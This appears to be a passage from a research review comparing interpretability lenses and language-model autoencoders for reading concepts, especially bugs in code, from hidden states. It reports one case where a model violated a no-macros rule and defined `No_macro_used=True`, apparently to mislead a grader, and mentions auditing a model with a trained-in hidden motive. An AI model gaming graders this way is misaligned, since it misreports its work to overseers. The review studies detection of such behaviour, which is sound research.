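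### Is GPT-2 too small?

Tests on other small models suggest that size alone doesn't explain the failure. An online tutorial, *The Jacobian lens*, fitted a J-lens to Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is only a little more than twice the size of GPT-2 medium. The fit used 100 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and took about 11 hours on a laptop. The tutorial then compared the lenses on six of Anthropic's prompt sets. The scores below, where higher is better, are based on an average of pass@k over many values of k. Pass@k is the share of known concepts that appear among the top k tokens at any layer.

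| Prompt set | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of arithmetic operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Questions with several steps | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Foreign-language prompts | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Unstated themes | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Rhymes | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The J-lens did better than the logit lens on all six, though neither worked well on the last two. It ranked the concept better than the logit lens did in about 60 per cent of cases at layer 17 of 24, but in only 16 per cent in the early layers.

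These scores measure something different from the GPT-2 experiment, which looked for the model's predicted token and the tokens after it. *JLence*, a public reimplementation for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, shows that this difference can greatly affect how the two lenses compare. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens's top token matched the model's final prediction at least as often as the J-lens's did. But when the same model completed a sentence about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the J-lens ranked "Paris" between 2 and 4 in layers 7 to 13, while the logit lens ranked it between 173 and 7,962 in the middle of the network.

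That example is a single prompt, and "Paris" is the answer rather than the intermediate step. A model could also link the tower to the city without representing the country, but "France", the step one would hope to see, did rank first at layer 6. So the J-lens can be worse at predicting the next token and still be better at finding concepts in the same model.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens also beat the logit lens on the next-token measure. At layer 19, its top token matched the model's final prediction at 11 per cent of positions, against 3 per cent for the logit lens. In Gemma 2 9B, the J-lens had a similar lead in the middle layers, but the logit lens overtook it near the final layer. These results are consistent with the J-lens doing better in larger models, but two model families are too few to separate the effect of size from that of other differences.

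*JLence* couldn't reproduce another of Anthropic's claims, that interfering with the directions found by the J-lens affects reasoning but leaves more automatic abilities largely intact. In Gemma 2 9B, removing 40 leading directions cut performance on multi-step reasoning by about 36 per cent, but removing random directions cut it by about 32 per cent. In the same model, swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answer for France's capital from Paris to Beijing, as intended, but also changed its answer for Germany's capital to Beijing. A direction that the readout labels "France" may therefore represent something broader, such as a European country.

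### Implementation, model or method

A simple programming error is unlikely to explain the GPT-2 result. When the experimenters replaced J_ℓ with the identity matrix, they got exactly the logit lens. When they made small changes to the hidden state, the final state moved as the computed slopes predicted, to within about one part in a million. Increasing the number of sequences from 30 to 150 made almost no difference, which agrees with the review's observation that 10 prompts work almost as well as Anthropic's 1,000.

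The choice of positions mattered far more. The J-lens's average rank in the early layers was 8,320 when the fit used every position. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each sequence reduced it to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 reduced it to 408. The logit lens still did better in every comparison, but the twentyfold improvement suggests that a few strange positions had distorted the average.

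The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so the J-lens has little drift to correct, and an imprecise average of slopes can easily do more harm than good. This and the focus on predicted tokens seem the most likely explanation for the J-lens's worse results, but that isn't proven, because the J-lens also did worse on later tokens. Running Anthropic's concept tests on GPT-2, and the GPT-2 experiment on Qwen3.5-0.8B, would separate the effect of the model from that of the measure.

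### Slopes and best-fitting lines

The J-lens applies one average matrix to every text, even though the model's derivatives change with the text. Two groups have tried to explain why the average works.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, start from the fact that a slope describes a curve well only near one point. The usual way to describe the whole curve with a straight line is to choose the line with the smallest squared error. They then use a result by the statistician Charles Stein, which shows that the average of the curve's slopes equals the slope of this best-fitting line if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

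The curve f(h) = h³ has slope 3h² at each point. If h is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If h is either −1 or 1, the average slope is still 3, but the line through the two points has slope 1.

If hidden states were Gaussian, the J-lens would therefore be close to the best linear prediction of the model's average later states. This is in tension with the review's explanation of why the J-lens beats the tuned lens. The reviewer compares the tuned lens to a regression, which also picks up what the later layers routinely work out. The J-lens uses an average slope, which measures what would change if the model represented a concept slightly more strongly. If the average slope were the same as the slope of the best-fitting line, the J-lens would also pick up what the later layers routinely work out.

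The assumptions behind the equality don't hold in real models. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that rogue dimensions make the distribution of hidden states far from Gaussian. Final states also depend on hidden states at other positions. A regression can use correlations between positions, while a slope measures only the effect of changing the state itself. The J-lens may therefore avoid skipping steps partly because the equality fails.

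Yan and colleagues measure the errors from curvature and from non-Gaussian states in Qwen3-8B. Both errors shrink towards the last layer, which would help explain why J-lens readouts are worst in early layers.

### A few strong pairs of positions

Yan and colleagues also examined which positions contribute most to the average. For each pair of positions, they squared the size of the slope table and called the result the Jacobian energy:

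```
energy(t, t') = ‖ ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t ‖²
```

A small share of the pairs of positions had most of the energy. Many strong pairs joined a position to itself or to one close by, especially in later layers. Yan and colleagues call this pattern "short horizons" because it mostly concerns the next token. Other strong pairs, which they call "sparse concepts", involved particular positions that affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones.

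If the weak pairs only add noise, leaving them out should improve the lens. Yan and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B with 200 WikiText examples and six sets of concept prompts. Their concept score counts the combinations of layer and position where a known concept appears in the top ten. Their next-token score counts back from the last layer to find how many layers in a row have the actual next token ranked first.

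| Position pairs in the average | Concept score | Next-token score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 0.94 |
| Strongest 50% | 18.60 | 0.98 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.14 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.00 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.45 | 0.98 |
| Only pairs with t = t' | 17.07 | 1.00 |
| All except pairs with t = t' | 15.02 | 0.63 |

Keeping the strongest fifth raised the concept score by 18 per cent. It helped with foreign-language prompts, spelling and arithmetic, but the score on multi-step questions fell slightly, from 16.58 to 16.35. Yan and colleagues tested only one model and describe the work as still in progress. The score can also rise because a concept appears in more readouts, even if the other nine tokens in the top ten are still irrelevant.

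In the last row, leaving out the same-position pairs weakened next-token prediction, as expected, but it also lowered the concept score, which should have held. Multi-step questions were the exception, with a small rise to 16.75. In this model, at least, the same slopes seem to support both kinds of readout, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to remove brackets from readouts on code.

### What survives the averaging

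Ostrow and colleagues explain the J-lens by asking which directions in the hidden state survive the averaging. If a change in one direction raises the score of the same word at every later position, averaging preserves that effect. Averaging largely cancels the effect of a change that raises a word's score at one position and lowers it at the next.

For a direction v of length 1, they split its strength in the J-lens into three factors:

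```
‖ J_ℓ v ‖ = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence
```

Magnitude is the average size of the effect. Lag coherence, from 0 to 1, is high when the effect stays the same from one later position to the next. Context coherence, also from 0 to 1, is high when the effect is the same in different texts.

As an invented example, consider two directions whose effects are the same in every program. A direction for a program's purpose changes the final state by 1 at each of the next four positions, so its magnitude, both coherences and its strength are all 1. A direction for an expected bracket has effects of 3, −1, −1 and 0 at those positions. Its magnitude is larger, at 1.25, but its average effect is only 0.25, so its lag coherence is 0.2 and its strength is 0.25. The purpose would therefore appear four times as strongly in the readout, although the bracket direction has the larger immediate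 effect.

This would help with code, where the expected kind of token changes constantly while the purpose of a function stays the same for many lines. But the formula that Ostrow and colleagues analyse includes only later positions, not the current one, whose final state predicts the next token. Anthropic's J-lens does include the current position, and Yan and colleagues found that same-position pairs were especially strong in later layers. Structural tokens could therefore still dominate readouts from later layers on code.

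To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues generated artificial sequences from three hidden quantities, each moving around a ring of possible values. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the sequences and compared them with an exact mathematical predictor. They could separately vary how long each quantity persisted, how fast it moved around its ring and how much its meaning depended on context.

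The J-lens ranked the quantities in the predicted order when they differed in persistence. When they differed in speed, the order was right in every training run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. The context test also gave the predicted order, but with more noise. The theory also predicted roughly how persistent a quantity had to be to overtake another in the lens's ranking. These are strong results for a small artificial problem, but they don't show that concepts and syntax in a real language model differ in the same way.

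Anthropic had found that its J-lens's directions accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the hidden states. A further result explains why the lens can pick out such directions. A direction can consistently affect later outputs even if the hidden state seldom moves far along it.

Ostrow and colleagues also propose variants that emphasise effects which change quickly from token to token. They suggest using these variants to study syntax, but have so far tested them only on the artificial sequences. On code, comparing such a variant with the ordinary J-lens could help separate structural tokens from longer-lasting concepts.

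### The R-lens and early layers

In *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, Blank and colleagues (2026) describe "trash tokens" such as a row of asterisks, `zinho`, `euw` and half of the Chinese word for "awkward". They suspect that errors accumulate as the slopes pass back through many layers. Their R-lens modifies the slopes in three places but leaves the model's computation unchanged.

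The normalisation step divides a vector by its own size. Doubling the vector doesn't change the output, so the ordinary slope along the vector's direction is zero. The R-lens treats the size as a constant, which stops that part of the signal from vanishing.

The MLPs often use a function called SiLU, which multiplies its input z by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on z. At z = −2 this multiplier is about 0.12, so the output is −0.24. The ordinary slope there is −0.09, so a slight increase in z makes the output more negative. The R-lens treats the multiplier as a constant, so it uses 0.12 as the slope.

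MLPs of this kind also multiply two branches together. If the branches hold 3 and 4, the product is 12. Multiplying each branch's value by its slope credits each branch with 12, for a total of 24. The R-lens halves both slopes, so the total matches the product, 12.

These rules come from an established method for tracing which parts of a network contributed to its output. With them, the matrix is closer to an estimate of how much each part of the hidden state contributed, and it no longer gives the exact effect of a small change.

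Blank and colleagues compared the R-lens and the J-lens on misspellings, rhymes, unstated themes, foreign-language prompts and two-step questions. They measured how often the relevant concept appeared in the top ten, averaged over layers. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest ordinary model they tested, or in the smallest model that sends each token through only some of its parts. It did better in all the others, and its lead grew with model size. In a question about the country where sushi originated, for example, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens didn't until layer 14. For the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, and the J-lens never showed it at that position.

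They also removed each lens's directions for the intermediate concepts in 30 two-step questions and sampled eight answers to each question. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens directions reduced accuracy much more than removing those of the J-lens or the logit lens, which is better evidence for the R-lens than clean readouts alone.

The largest gain was in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, but that comparison favours the R-lens. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the published collection of these lenses, the researchers tried several sets of rules for that model and chose the one with the best readouts. The ordinary J-lens has no comparable rules to tune. The researchers used the same three rules for all the dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token), so the gains there are easier to interpret.

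Blank and colleagues conclude that the early layers contain readable concepts that the J-lens fails to decode. The examples support this for some facts and spellings, but many of the early R-lens readouts show only the current token or something similar, such as "fifth" after "fourth". On code, such a lens might show brackets instead of `zinho` at bracket positions. The readout would be more accurate, but someone looking for the program's purpose would still consider it noise.

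The R-lens also can't display a name that has no token of its own. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* points out that the R-lens changes which directions stand out but keeps the same vocabulary. Another option is to avoid the early layers. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, uses the J-lens two thirds of the way through each model, after the noisy early layers and before the last layers shift to predicting the next token.

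### Removing what every readout shares

The J-lens can also show the same irrelevant tokens on different inputs because the hidden states have a large component in common. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) found that models that take images had the same uninformative tokens near the top of the ranking for different pictures, which pushed the name of the object down. Before applying the lens, they subtracted the average hidden state of many ordinary photographs at the same layer.

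Subtracting an average of this kind is also one of the checks that might separate filler from content on code. The results on images give it some practical support, although code differs from photographs. Huang and Wang also changed how they fit the lens for the language part of the model. Because pictures take up far more positions than questions do, they averaged the slopes within each kind of position and then gave each kind equal weight. A lens for code could do the same for names, brackets and whitespace, so that the most frequent tokens don't dominate the fit.

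### Code prompts in the tests

Among these works, only Ostrow and colleagues clearly used program code. They measured slopes in four language models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, on 96 prompts from 16 sources. Six prompts were Python, six were JavaScript and six were SQL queries with their table definitions. They cut each prompt to its first 57 tokens.

They used these prompts to compare the slopes in individual texts with the average, and found that the average had quite a different structure. They didn't report lens readouts on the code or compare its slopes with those of the prose, so the experiment doesn't show whether one average suits both code and prose.

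The concept tests used ordinary sentences, verse and arithmetic. Yan and colleagues and the Qwen3.5-0.8B tutorial also fitted their lenses to WikiText, as did Petrowitsch and colleagues for their work on backdoors. The lenses for Qwen 3.6 27B were fitted to only 25 passages from the Pile, which includes some source code, but so few passages can't have contained much of it.

A J-lens fitted to encyclopedia articles may miss effects that are consistent in programs but rare in prose. Since about ten prompts seem to be enough for a usable fit, a researcher could test this by fitting one lens to code and another to prose, then comparing their readouts on the same unseen programs. If both gave the same brackets and fragments, the fitting text would be an unlikely cause of the noise.

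## Readouts in phrases and sentences

Even a J-lens fitted to code would show one vocabulary token per entry, so it might give `race` but never "race condition". Since 2024, researchers have developed several ways to get whole phrases or sentences out of a hidden state. Sentences are much easier to read than a column of fragments, but in most of these methods a language model generates them, and it can generate plausible text about almost anything. This makes it hard to tell how much of the text comes from the hidden state and how much is made up.

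### A hidden state in a new prompt

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, use a model to describe its own hidden states and need little preparation. Both methods run the model on some text and save the hidden state of interest. They then run the model on a second prompt, which asks for a description, and insert the saved state there. The model continues this second prompt in ordinary text, so the answer can be several words long.

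Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, adapted Patchscopes to models that generate images as well as text. For a question about which continent the biggest land animal lives on, they saved the hidden state at "animal" and put it in place of "thing" in the prompt "a photo of a thing". The resulting image showed an elephant, which the question never mentions. Across three models, this procedure revealed the unnamed object in 33 per cent of a set of test questions, compared with 3 per cent when they wrote the plain word "animal" into the prompt instead of using the saved state, so most of the successes depended on the hidden state.

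This kind of control is essential because a model asked for a description will produce one whatever state it receives. Braun and colleagues mention that the text versions can favour the model's own expectations over the inserted state. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* describes a 2026 follow-up, Faithful-Patchscopes, which found that familiar word associations can override what the state contains. In code, for example, a function called `sort_list` might actually shuffle its input. The model might then produce the description "sorts a list" because of the function's name, even if the hidden state represented the shuffling.

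### Descriptions that can rebuild the state

One way to test a description is to see whether it contains enough information to rebuild the hidden state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made this test the training objective. They start with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce the original state. Together they form a natural language autoencoder. Its score is the share of variance explained:

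```
score = 1 − average of ‖h − rebuilt h‖² / average of ‖h − mean state‖²
```

A reconstructor that always returned the average state would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Untrained copies don't work because the verbalizer has never been given a middle-layer state in place of a token, so it produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both copies on summaries first. They cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the hidden states, and the reconstructor learned to produce the hidden states from the summaries. This gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. In the next stage, the verbalizer wrote descriptions of each state and received a higher reward when the reconstructor's output was closer to the original state. The reconstructor continued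 training at the same time, and scores rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The instructions for the summaries called for structural expectations as well as topics, and one example was an open bracket that needs closing. An autoencoder trained this way would therefore probably still describe expected brackets in code, but in sentences, which would make them easier to separate from statements about the program's purpose.

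In one of their cases, a coding task told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros. The model used one anyway and defined a variable, `No_macro_used=True`. The descriptions of its hidden states presented the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, but the model's output mentioned neither a grader nor a trick. A list of single tokens could hardly have expressed that explanation of the variable.

In another test, an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that investigators with an autoencoder but no access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Investigators without an autoencoder succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other tools for inspecting hidden states. The autoencoder's descriptions therefore contained useful information, although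 most attempts still failed.

The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the second stage alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, and it produces an autoencoder for only one layer. The verbalizer then generates about 500 tokens for every hidden state, which would be about 18,000 tokens for the 36-token Python function that adds two numbers.

### Invented details and how to check for them

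The descriptions often contain false statements. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme about a carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, although reconstruction improved. General themes were right more often than names, quotations and other details, and even the false details were usually related to the text.

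One of several checks tests whether the verbalizer and the reconstructor have developed a private code, in which the words no longer mean what they seem to. If they had, paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French should ruin the reconstruction, but these changes reduced the score only slightly.

They also deleted individual claims from the descriptions. On average, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the results were too noisy to judge any single claim. Repetition was a more practical guide, because claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Checking for repetition helps catch random inventions, but it may work less well against a mistaken guess that neighbouring hidden states all make more likely.

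Another check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In the rhyme, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made similar changes to related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's hidden state. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. In a second experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often.

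Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they measured accuracy only for claims about the input text. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check because there is no text to compare them with.

In a 2026 test of openly available autoencoders for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, few descriptions contained a coherent line of reasoning, and they didn't reliably predict the model's answer or explain its mistakes. The models had to answer competition mathematics problems immediately, without written working, so any reasoning had to happen inside a single pass. The experimenters read the description at the last position before the answer. Some descriptions were impressive. For the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), Gemma's included the correct formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2.

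Even the good descriptions might be invented, because a verbalizer that could guess the problem and the answer from the hidden state could make up the steps in between. The real descriptions rebuilt the states no better than one could reasonably expect from descriptions made up this way. Editing the descriptions didn't provide convincing evidence here either. Among 65 of Gemma's wrong answers that looked correctable, steering with the edited description corrected 11, while steering with the edit from a randomly chosen other problem corrected 10.

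The result leaves open whether autoencoders can reveal reasoning. Gemma and Llama each solved only 45 of the 123 easiest problems, so there may often have been little reasoning to find, and the autoencoders for Anthropic's models may be better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that a verbalizer has less opportunity to fabricate details than a model that answers questions about a hidden state, because the verbalizer receives neither the original text nor a leading question. Still, a description of a bug could arise in the same way as the mathematical steps, if the verbalizer recovers enough of the program to detect the bug itself.

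### A direction for each common word

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the J-lens, describes the template lens in an appendix. This lens reads a state using a fixed list of about 12,700 common words, rather than by writing free text. The list includes words that take more than one token, such as "blackmail".

To find the direction for "blackmail", the researchers had Claude write short passages on different topics that lead naturally to the word but stop just before it. They ran the model on these passages and averaged its hidden states at the last position. Then they subtracted the average for the other words, which is called centring, and multiplied the result by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which is called whitening:

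```
t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)
```

Here μ_w is the average state before the word w, μ is the overall average, Σ is the covariance matrix and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable.

Whitening reduces the influence of entries that vary a lot whatever the word is. Suppose the average state before "blackmail" differs from the overall average by 2 in one entry and by 1 in another. If the two entries vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1, whitening turns (2, 1) into about (0.02, 1), so the second entry now counts about fifty times as much as the first. A rogue dimension would lose most of its influence in the same way.

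The template lens scores a hidden state by how well it lines up with each word's direction, without using the unembedding matrix. On a model's transcript about blackmailing someone, the J-lens gave the fragments `black` and `ext`, while the template lens gave "blackmail". On 126 questions with an unstated intermediate concept of one to four tokens, the J-lens did well on one-token concepts and much worse on longer ones, while the template lens did about equally well on all lengths.

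On code, a template lens would give no brackets, because its list consists of words. The readout would look cleaner, but this would not show that the hidden state contained a clearer concept. The lens also produces its own filler, a small set of words that ranked highly on many unrelated transcripts, which the researchers deleted from the list.

A more serious problem is that the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes skips to the answer in early layers. This is understandable, since each direction comes from places where the model is about to write the word. The method finds states that usually precede a word, but it doesn't test whether changing a state in that word's direction would make the model produce the word.

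The fixed list also limits the template lens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts* built a version with 38,400 entries, about three times as many as the original, but the list contained only 25.7 per cent of the concepts in the paper's test questions. No list made in advance can include all the names that programmers invent.

### Ten phrases for one state

The oracle lens, from the same appendix, does away with the list. The researchers first trained a reconstructor, using templates as examples, to turn any phrase into a template-like direction. They then trained a second model, the oracle, to propose phrases for a given hidden state. Its reward depended on how much of the state a weighted sum of the phrases' directions could reproduce:

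```
h ≈ c₁ · d(phrase 1) + c₂ · d(phrase 2) + … ,  with every weight c ≥ 0
```

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the oracle lens's reconstructions explained 31 per cent of the whitened variance on average. Whitening rescales the states so that a few large dimensions can't dominate. The autoencoders' scores of 60 to 80 per cent were calculated without whitening, so they aren't directly comparable, but *Verbalizable Representations* describes the oracle lens's reconstructions as considerably less accurate.

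Some of the missing information may have no useful name. The researchers also broke hidden states down into a large set of learned directions and found one that marks the loop variable in a loop that counts down. The top J-lens tokens for that direction were unrelated to its apparent role. A model needs such information to write correct code, but a phrase-level method that left it out might be no less useful to someone looking for concepts.

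The researchers suspect that the oracle lens produces less false content than an autoencoder. Its reconstructor stays fixed while the oracle trains, so the two can't adapt to each other's errors. The reconstruction must also be a plain sum of directions the reconstructor learned beforehand. The argument is sensible, but they support it with examples rather than a count of false phrases.

### The bug in the dictionary loop

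One example is a Python function that deletes entries from a dictionary while looping over it. The following function, invented for illustration, has the same kind of bug:

```
def remove_empty(d):
    for k, v in d.items():
        if not v:
            del d[k]
    return d
```

Python normally stops with an error when a dictionary changes size while a loop is iterating over it. At the indentation before the function's `return`, the oracle lens gave "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed".

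The first phrase describes the bug well. The second is close to Python's message, but Python raises a `RuntimeError` here, not a `TypeError`. The hidden state might represent the wrong error, or the oracle might have given the wrong name to a correct idea. As with the autoencoders, the theme is right but a detail is wrong.

At `for k` inside a code block, the oracle lens gave `, v in list(d.items(`, which is likely to be the code that comes next. This is the start of the usual safe way to loop over a dictionary while deleting entries, because `list` makes a copy that the deletions don't change. The phrase might reflect some expectation of a deletion, but it's also common Python, so it is only weak evidence of one.

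When the researchers let the model continue from the indentation, it wrote only `return d`. A logit lens that showed `return` at this position would therefore be correct, though someone looking for a concept might dismiss it as noise. The oracle lens suggests that the same position also held information about what was wrong with the code. This fits the idea that a predictable next token can make a concept in the same vector hard to see, although the example doesn't show how the vector represents both.

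### Where to read a program

*Verbalizable Representations* reports a similar split in other texts. At most positions, the oracle's phrases were guesses at upcoming text, but at full stops, line breaks and the ends of messages, they were often comments on the situation. The oracle was rewarded in the same way at every position, so the researchers think the difference comes from the hidden states.

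This agrees with other work. Razzhigaev and colleagues could reconstruct earlier text best from punctuation and small words, and in the replication of the J-lens on Qwen, tokens that describe a passage appeared at paragraph breaks. In two of the models that Braun and colleagues tested, formatting tokens after the question revealed the unnamed object more often than any single word in the question did. So line breaks and indentation are probably good places to look for what a program does, even though the logit lens is likely to show mostly structural tokens there.

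However, the dictionary loop is weak evidence for this advice. The indentation comes after the whole loop, but `for k` comes before the deletion that causes the bug, so there was no bug to detect at that point. The two readouts could therefore differ because of how much of the program the model had processed, rather than because of the kind of token. A fairer comparison would use an ordinary name and a delimiter that both come after the deletion, in many programs, with repaired versions of the same programs as controls.

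A method that reads only one layer can easily miss a concept, because depth matters as well as position. In the investigation of the model with a hidden motive, an autoencoder just before the midpoint revealed terms for the motive. Autoencoders two thirds of the way through the model didn't, though they often revealed particular behaviours that followed from it. Braun and colleagues found an even sharper change in the model Show-o2. Just before the answer, the unnamed object appeared in pictures for 11 of 15 questions at layer 24, and for none at layer 27.

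### Candidate phrases and a separate test

Concept Lens, introduced in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, writes a phrase and tests it in separate steps. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the intermediate concept is "black hole". At a middle layer, the J-lens ranked `black` eighth.

Concept Lens takes `black` and other tokens from the J-lens's ranking and has the model complete each one, with the original sentence as context, which produces candidate phrases such as "black hole". To test a candidate, it gives the model a new prompt with an instruction to remember the phrase, followed by an unrelated sentence about Paris being the capital of France. The hidden states during that sentence still contain information about the phrase. Concept Lens subtracts what these states have in common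 for all phrases and averages the results to get a direction for "black hole". It then uses the J-lens's matrices to convert this direction to the layer of interest, and scores the phrase by how well the converted direction matches the original hidden state. Phrases and single tokens are ranked together by score.

The most direct test of these directions used 500 words that are normally single tokens, so the J-lens already has a direction for each. The researchers split every word in two, for example "airport" into `air` and `port`, and derived a direction from the pieces. Of the 500 known directions, the one closest to the derived direction belonged to the correct word in 98.0 to 99.8 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Using only the first piece, or averaging the two, worked at most 66.8 per cent of the time. The method can therefore recover a word from its pieces, as fragmented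 identifiers would require. But these were ordinary words familiar to the model, and a programmer's own names may be harder.

Finding an unstated concept was much harder. The researchers had GPT-5.5 write incomplete sentences like the one about the black hole, then tested five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on the 2,400 sentences that passed their checks. The concept reached the top ten at one or more layers in 36.6 per cent of cases with the J-lens, 54.5 per cent with the R-lens and 21.7 per cent with the template lens. When the researchers added the correct phrase to the candidates, the figure was between 80.2 and 98.8 per cent, which shows that most failures occurred because the correct phrase was never a candidate.

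Concept Lens is also far cheaper to prepare than the other two methods. The study gives these figures for Qwen3.6-27B, not counting the cost of fitting a J-lens:

| Method | Layers | Preparation, in A100 GPU-hours | Paid use of other models | Typical time per readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens | 52 | 0.05–0.1 | None | 4.4 seconds |
| Template lens | 52 | 20–30 | $1,500–2,000 | 0.56 seconds |
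| Oracle lens | 1 | 2,000–4,000 (estimate) | None | 5.1 seconds |

Because the model sees the original text when it completes the candidates, a sensible phrase may come from the text alone. The researchers tested this by ranking a fixed set of candidates by how likely the model was to write them, without using the hidden state. For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, this ranking put the correct phrase in the top ten 88.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.0 per cent for Concept Lens, so much of the success in that model doesn't require reading the hidden state. The gap was much larger for Llama 3.1 8B, with 70.6 per cent for the ranking and 98.3 per cent for Concept Lens. These figures cover only cases where the correct phrase was already a candidate.

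To test whether the ranking depends on the hidden state, the researchers kept the candidates and their directions the same but replaced the hidden state with one from a paired sentence about a different concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, the original concept's share of top-ten places among the candidates fell from 71.1 to 1.0 per cent, and the other models also showed large falls, so the ranking does depend on the hidden state. The researchers also replaced one concept's direction with another's in the running model. In 15.7 to 59.4 per cent of cases, the other concept's answer entered the top ten and the original answer dropped out, compared with 1.4 to 9.8 per cent for the template lens.

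All of these questions are English sentences. About 6 per cent concern science, computing and technology, but none asks the model to read a program. The closest example to a bug is a logic puzzle with contradictory statements. Llama 3.1 8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to both this puzzle and a consistent version, but the readout contained "contradiction between the statements" only for the contradictory one.

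The swap would work well on code. One could take a faulty dictionary loop and a repaired one, keep "delete keys while iterating" among the candidates for both, and compare the phrase's rank at the indentation before `return`. A high rank for only the faulty loop would be good evidence that the hidden state represents the bug. If the phrase ranked equally high for both, it would probably describe dictionary loops in general.
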